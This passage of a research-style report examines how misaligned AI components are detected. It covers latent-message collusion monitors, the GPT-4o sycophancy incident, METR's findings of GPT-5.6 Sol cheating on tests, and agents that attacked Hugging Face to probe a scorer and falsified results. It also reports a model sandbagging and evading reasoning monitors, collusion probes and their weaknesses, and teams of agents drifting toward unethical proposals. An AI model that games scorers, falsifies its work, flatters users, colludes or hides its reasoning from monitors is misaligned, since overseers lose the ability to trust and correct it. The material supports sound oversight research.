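Layer 3 uses a sparse autoencoder trained on normal messages, with at most 16 features active at once. S₃ is the sum of the reconstruction error, the number of active features that never appeared in normal messages, and a term that is larger when the active features are rare.

The threshold for each layer is the 95th percentile of its scores on normal messages. The monitor applies the layers in order, moving to the next only if the message exceeds the current threshold. It then ranks messages by how far they get. A message that stops at layer 1 scores below 1, one that stops at layer 2 scores between 1 and 2, one that stops at layer 3 scores between 2 and 3, and one that exceeds all three thresholds scores above 3. A message that does not exceed the first threshold therefore always ranks below one that does, however much it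 changes the receiver's bid.

### How well the layers worked

Kaur and colleagues tested four models, each paired with a copy of itself. The figures are AUCs for telling collusion from harmless cases.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.750 | 0.994 | 0.782 | 1.000 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.788 | 0.988 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.990 |
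| Vicuna-7B | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.803 | 0.994 |
| Mean | 0.758 | 0.814 | 0.781 | 0.993 |

The sequence does far better than any layer alone, probably because the layers make different mistakes. For example, layer 1 scores a suspicious message even when the platform has blocked its delivery, and such cases count as harmless in the test. Layer 2 can exclude them because a blocked message doesn't change the bid. The order of the layers also matters. When the researchers summed the logarithms of the three scores instead of applying the layers in order, the mean AUC was only 0.824.

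When the sender and receiver came from different model families, the researchers needed connectors to translate between them, which they also fitted on normal messages. They tried a flexible linear map, a map restricted mostly to rotation, and a small neural network. The sequence's mean AUC was between 0.851 and 0.857 for all three, and 0.854 overall. The AUC for layers 1 and 3 fell to about 0.63, so translated messages seem harder to sort into normal and abnormal.

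Several features of the experiment make these figures hard to apply elsewhere. In some positive cases, the collusion was in the public text and the latent message was ordinary, so 0.993 is not the AUC for harmful latent messages alone. Another experiment, with 25 to 100 bidders, counted only latent collusion as positive. The sequence scored between 0.917 and 1.000, layer 2 scored 1.000 every time, and layers 1 and 3 scored between 0.500 and 0.667. But each test ranked only one harmful message against three controls for the same decision, and in the smallest auction the monitor had only one normal message to learn from.

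The perfect score for layer 2 also depends partly on the controls, because the blocked version of each decision must be available when the monitor scores the message. A platform that runs the receiver could produce this version by repeating the decision without the message, which would take roughly twice the computation. That is practical when the receiver chooses from a short list of bids, but much harder when it writes a long answer or takes many steps.

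The receiver was also told that a private signal would follow and that it should work out the signal's strategic intent. The signal was a fixed vector chosen in advance, so the experiment shows how well the monitor detects one known signal sent to a prepared receiver. It provides little evidence about messages whose effects arise by accident in training.

The monitor can also score highly when collusion does little harm. Latent collusion lowered the auction's revenue by 11 to 12 credits with three of the models but by only 0.62 with Vicuna-7B, for which the monitor's AUC was still 0.994. The monitor seems to detect the experimental conditions about equally well whether or not the seller loses much revenue.

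Kaur and colleagues also tested what a platform could do about a harmful message. Rerunning the agents' decisions with neutral instructions and messages reduced the share of very low bids by 47.3 percentage points, while adding instructions to behave independently reduced it by only 2.0 points. The rerun completely restored the normal distribution of bids, but the researchers point out that this was guaranteed because the neutral runs defined what counted as normal.

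### Why neither method identifies the objective

The audit tests whether message content affects the receiver, and the monitor checks whether a message is abnormal and changes the receiver's action in a harmful direction. A connector could do badly on either test without having learned a proxy objective, or do well on both despite having learned one.

If a connector had learned to get the receiver to answer instead of passing on a useful plan, it would do this in every message, including those a platform collects as examples of normal communication. Layers 1 and 3 would then treat the fault as normal. Layer 2 might still detect it by comparing the receiver's behaviour with and without the message, but only if someone had already decided which changes count as harmful.

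In the audit, the same connector might have a CAG near zero, because a message about any problem would push the receiver equally well. But a connector that passes on an excellent plan would also have a CAG near zero if the receiver could solve the problems alone. A large CAG is also hard to interpret, because the content that matters could be a fact, a guess at the answer, or a sign that the problem is difficult.

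A tester could choose between these explanations by combining private information with a disagreement case. For example, both agents could receive a maths problem containing a wrong number, but only the sender would get a note correcting it. The receiver should use the corrected number if the connector passes on what the sender knows, and the wrong number if the connector only pushes the receiver to answer. The tester would first need to check that the sender can use the note when it answers alone, and that the connector can transmit numbers.

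## Deployed systems: incidents and monitoring

When a deployed model misbehaves, nobody has planted the fault, so investigators have no known answer to check their conclusions against. They have to work out from training records, test scores and logs whether the model learned a different objective, and often they can't tell whether the training signal or the model's generalisation caused the problem.

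### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces a model update's sycophancy to the reward used in training. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

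Adding user ratings to the training signal can make training favour flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose a frank answer scores 7 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Training on the primary signal alone favours the frank answer. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank answer gets 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4 and the flattering one gets 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9, so training favours the flattering answer even though it scores lower on the primary signal.

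If OpenAI's explanation is right, this was misspecification, because the model learned the behavior that the combined reward encouraged, and that behavior didn't match OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. OpenAI calls the explanation an early assessment and doesn't report testing it by retraining the model without the new signal.

The checks before release failed for different reasons. The model generally did well on tests with fixed sets of questions, but none of those that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also tried each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. It then gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A test that uses the same proxy as the training signal cannot reveal cases where that proxy and the intended objective disagree. The user trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and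 usage patterns, so flattery that raised the reward in training would probably raise the trial's results too.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem became clear after two days of monitoring early use. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

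The testers' unease was the only warning before release, which is a good reason to take such impressions seriously. But nobody has published how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so the false alarm rate is unknown. OpenAI now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

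### Two ways to score GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also pursue a high test score instead of the task it was given. The research organisation METR (2026) encountered this in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's estimate for the model depends almost entirely on how the cheating is counted.

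| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The first and last rows resemble the specified return and the proxy return in the maze experiments. The model does much worse when judged on the intended task than on the score alone, which suggests that it kept its skills but often used them to exploit the scorer. Unlike the mouse in the maze, a cheating model might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Any cheating that METR missed counts as success in all three rows, which inflates the estimates. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a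 robust measurement.

METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. It is also unclear which step of training went wrong. If OpenAI's training tasks had similar bugs and rewarded solutions that exploited them, the model learned to do exactly what it was rewarded for. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

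### Inferring what a group of agents wanted

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym attacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' motives. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

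A mistake in the benchmark gave many of the agents impossible tasks. Such tasks are unplanned disagreement cases. An agent that pursues the intended goal should report that the task can't be done, while one that pursues a passing score has a reason to look for another way to pass.

METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked. The agents don't seem to have needed the attack to get the answers, because within hours of making contact with each other, they had found a way to produce the answer that the benchmark expected for any of their tasks. But they didn't think this was enough, because they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained it. From 10 July until the attack began, most of their messages were about getting around the evaluation, and they often stated this aim in their reasoning.

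OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents were worried about, so an agent that maximised the real score would have submitted the answer. An auditor who tried to infer the agents' goal from their actions and the real scoring rule would therefore have been puzzled. The actions make sense only given what the agents believed about the scorer, which their reasoning and messages showed.

"Get a passing score" doesn't predict everything the agents did, either. Some ran experiments that put their own task at risk to gather information for the others. This behavior doesn't cleanly separate the goal of raising an agent's own score from the goal of helping the group succeed, because some of these agents thought they had little to lose. They had little budget left, or believed they had already seen the answer in a way that would disqualify them. METR also describes the agents as generally inclined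 to help their "peers".

At least 96 of the transcripts, roughly 7%, contained actions or results that an agent had falsified. All the examples METR saw were small tests, but larger falsifications might have been harder to spot. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on it and the agents had learned to ignore the possibility that scorers would read it. Here the reasoning may have been more trustworthy than the record of actions, although people often assume the reverse.

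The researchers also couldn't read that much text themselves, so they had AI agents read most of it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. One estimate was that 20% of the agents being studied were interested in altering their transcripts, but looser criteria gave about 50%. A small share of the activity was missing, and some of the published reasoning is paraphrased to protect OpenAI's trade secrets. These problems affect the percentages more than the conclusion about the scorer, which the studied agents' messages, reasoning and actions all support.

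The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to check whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it. Without that step, investigators can describe what a model pursues but cannot tell whether it learned to do so from the reward.

### Monitors that read reasoning

METR read the agents' reasoning after the event, whereas a reasoning monitor checks it continuously. The monitor is usually a second language model that reads an agent's chain of thought (what it writes to itself while working) and its actions, and flags anything suspicious.

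OpenAI has used a monitor on its own coding agents. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the monitor reviews tens of millions of interactions and flags actions that depart from what the user wanted or break internal rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a similar system for GPT-6 Astra that covers all tool use by outside customers. OpenAI also requires such models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use them.

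A monitor like this is useful only if the model's reasoning shows what the model is doing, and Astra's shows less than its predecessor's. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating content in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, the safety document published with the model, as describing a "substantial decrease" from earlier models.

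OpenAI says most of these findings come from tests that told the model to hide. It has seen no sign that Astra conceals messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, so it thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

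Those two findings are hard to interpret together, because a model that is harder to monitor will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of the next one's, the number of flags would halve with no change in conduct. Astra's other test results suggest that at least part of the improvement is real, but the number of flags alone can't establish this. METR made a related point in June, when it found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR said that it might worry more about later models that showed much less misbehaviour.

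To tell whether a model is behaving better or its monitor is missing more, a developer needs cases in which the misbehaviour is already known. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) created some by inserting failures, such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions, into recorded coding sessions, and had 16 language models rate how serious the failures were. This tests the monitor, but not how openly the monitored model would reason about its own failures. To test that, the developer has to get each new model to misbehave and measure how often the monitor detects it.

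A model's reasoning may also move out of its written chain of thought. OpenAI built Astra with looped Transformers, a design that passes internal states through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, less by Astra itself than by the possibility that other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI concluded from the Astra tests that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

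### How many alerts are real

Even a monitor that catches most bad messages can produce alerts that are nearly all false, because bad messages are rare. Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is bad, and that a monitor detects 90% of bad messages with a false alarm rate of 5%. These are the expected results for a million messages:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
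| Harmless | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 alerts are real, or 1.8%. In general, if p is the share of bad messages, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Catching every bad message would raise the share of flagged messages that are bad to only 2.0%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. An AUC doesn't show this difference because it summarises performance over all thresholds, most of which would be useless in practice.

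A second check on each alert also helps. If another monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 24% of the messages flagged by both would be bad. This is one reason to run checks in sequence, as the three-layer monitor for latent messages does. But two monitors that read the same text will often make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain.

An alert that is correct 1.8% of the time can still help in choosing which messages a person should read, because a flagged message is 18 times as likely to be bad as one picked at random. Such an alert would be a poor reason to block a message automatically. The volume of alerts is also a problem, since a 5% false alarm rate on ten million interactions would mean about 500,000 false alerts.

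Someone looking for a faulty component rather than a single bad message can combine evidence from many messages. In the example, a component that sends 1 bad message in 1,000 would trigger alerts on 5.085% of its messages, while a harmless one would trigger them on 5%. It would take about 270,000 messages for this difference to reach twice its standard error, even if the 5% were known exactly. A slight change in the kind of questions users ask could easily shift the false alarm rate by more than 0.085 percentage points.

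### What collusion monitors detect

Some researchers have trained probes to detect agents that secretly work together. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tests such probes on NARCBench, a benchmark in which the colluding agents are told to collude. Mohsin and Rahman argue in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026) that these probes mostly detect the instruction to collude.

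In Mohsin and Rahman's main experiment, three to eight copies of the model Qwen3-14B discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between a fair option and a "target". In 1,000 of the discussions, some agents receive secret instructions to steer the group towards the target. Mohsin and Rahman added a control that earlier tests lacked, in which agents receive the same instructions along with a note saying that they have decided to refuse.

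A probe trained in the NARCBench way couldn't tell the colluders from the refusers, with an AUC of 0.46. Another published detector was also responding to whether an agent had received the instructions. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but only 19% of ordinary agents. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt this detector because its code wasn't available.

They then trained a stronger probe with refusers among its harmless examples. Scored before the vote, it caught 86% of the attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%. But when they removed the instructions and private messages from the agents' input and scored the same public messages again, its AUC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The unfamiliar inputs may have caused some of this drop. Even with the full input, though, the probe also flagged 59% of cases in which the agents had received the instructions but never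 acted on them.

The timing of the test also matters. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the target reached an AUC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

A component that learned the wrong objective in training has no secret instructions for a probe to detect, so two further experiments are more relevant to it. In one, all the special agents got the same prompt and chose whether to join the collusion. A probe trained on those choices still separated colluders from refusers with an AUC of 0.73 after the instructions were removed, so the activations contain some information about the decision. In the other, Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into adapters, without mentioning collusion in any prompt. The probes identified these agents with an AUC of 0.995, even from messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target.

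The adapter result is encouraging, but it has a weakness common to tests that use planted objectives. The colluding agents' adapters were trained on replies that colluders wrote in the earlier discussions, and Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that the probes may be detecting some other trace of those replies rather than collusion.

The measured rates can go into the formula above. If 1 group in 1,000 colludes, the share of real alerts would be:

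| Monitor, before the vote | Attempts caught | False alarm rate | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reader of the agents' public positions | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Probe trained on the agents' own choices | 45% | 1% | 4.3% |
| Stronger probe, which mostly reads the instructions | 86% | 1% | 7.9% |
| The same probe with a stricter threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 41% |

The last row looks usable, but it relies on a larger set of 3,894 harmless discussions, where a 0.1% false-alarm rate means about four false alarms. The probe in that row would also lose most of its signal in cases where nobody had written the instructions down.

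Reading the conversation did so badly because in 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* reports something similar for agents that judged each other's work and that nobody had told to collude. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds, but an agent put the collusion into words in only two of those. The paper leaves open whether the other cases were deliberate or just poor judgement, which is hard to settle when neither the text nor an instruction reveals the motive.

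### Teams that behave worse than their members

Agents can also misbehave as a group without secretly colluding. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on two software tasks and ten consultancy tasks based on conduct that US regulators had penalised. In all 12 tasks, the most profitable solution conflicts with ethical behaviour. They scored each solution from 0 to 1 for business value and for ethics, using the published principles behind Anthropic's Claude models to grade the consultancy proposals.

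In one task, a bank wants to make more money from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent declined to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory, and proposed financial health programmes instead. A team of agents running the same model proposed to identify customers in low-income areas and offer them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. Shen and colleagues scored the single agent 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

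Refusals explain only part of the difference between single agents and teams. Single agents refuse more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but excluding refusals reduced the average gap for Opus 4.1 only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original scale of 1 to 7. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, also found a gap on a sample of 74. They gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the teams 0.38, while the automatic grader gave 0.85 and 0.42.

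Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and offer two reasons. Managers split the work into narrow parts, and agents working on one part, such as the financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole. Agents who did raise concerns often got no reply, and the other agents then left them off their emails. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, although it had written a more balanced method itself.

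The gap varies a good deal between models. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 on a sepsis treatment task, but stayed at 0.142 on a news recommendation task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed differences in only some scenarios. A team is therefore not always worse than its members, and a better model sometimes removes the problem.

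No training took place between the two conditions, so none of the agents had learned a new objective. But the team's output looks as if it came from a system whose main objective was profit. No audit of the single model would have caught this, because the fault was in how the work and messages were divided among the agents.

### What to check again after retraining

These cases, together with the earlier experiments, support repeating several checks whenever a component is retrained, even if the change looks small.

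- Test disagreement cases for every signal that the new training added or reweighted, and score them by something other than that signal. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o failed on this point.
- Measure refusals of harmful requests and of harmless ones that look similar. An old result can't be carried over, because in Huzaifa and colleagues' experiments a change of training method alone was enough to alter how often a system complied.
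- Test the whole system as well as the new part. OpenAI's individual changes had each looked beneficial, and Shen and colleagues' teams consisted of models that behaved better alone.
- Measure the monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate again. Astra shows that a new model can be harder to read than the old one. Mohsin and Rahman found that the false alarm rate they had set no longer held when they merely reworded the prompts, and retraining changes the activations that a probe reads.
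- Have people use the system without a script and read its worst transcripts. Average scores hid most of the saboteurs in the audit by Treutlein and colleagues.

For a connector, the swap test also belongs on the list. It needs only a few hundred questions and shows whether the receiver still uses the message's content, but all the evidence for it comes from research systems.

No developer appears to have reported auditing a learned connector in a deployed system. The monitoring OpenAI describes for Astra covers chains of thought and tool use. Such monitoring would cover the text a receiver writes after it gets a latent message, but not the message itself.
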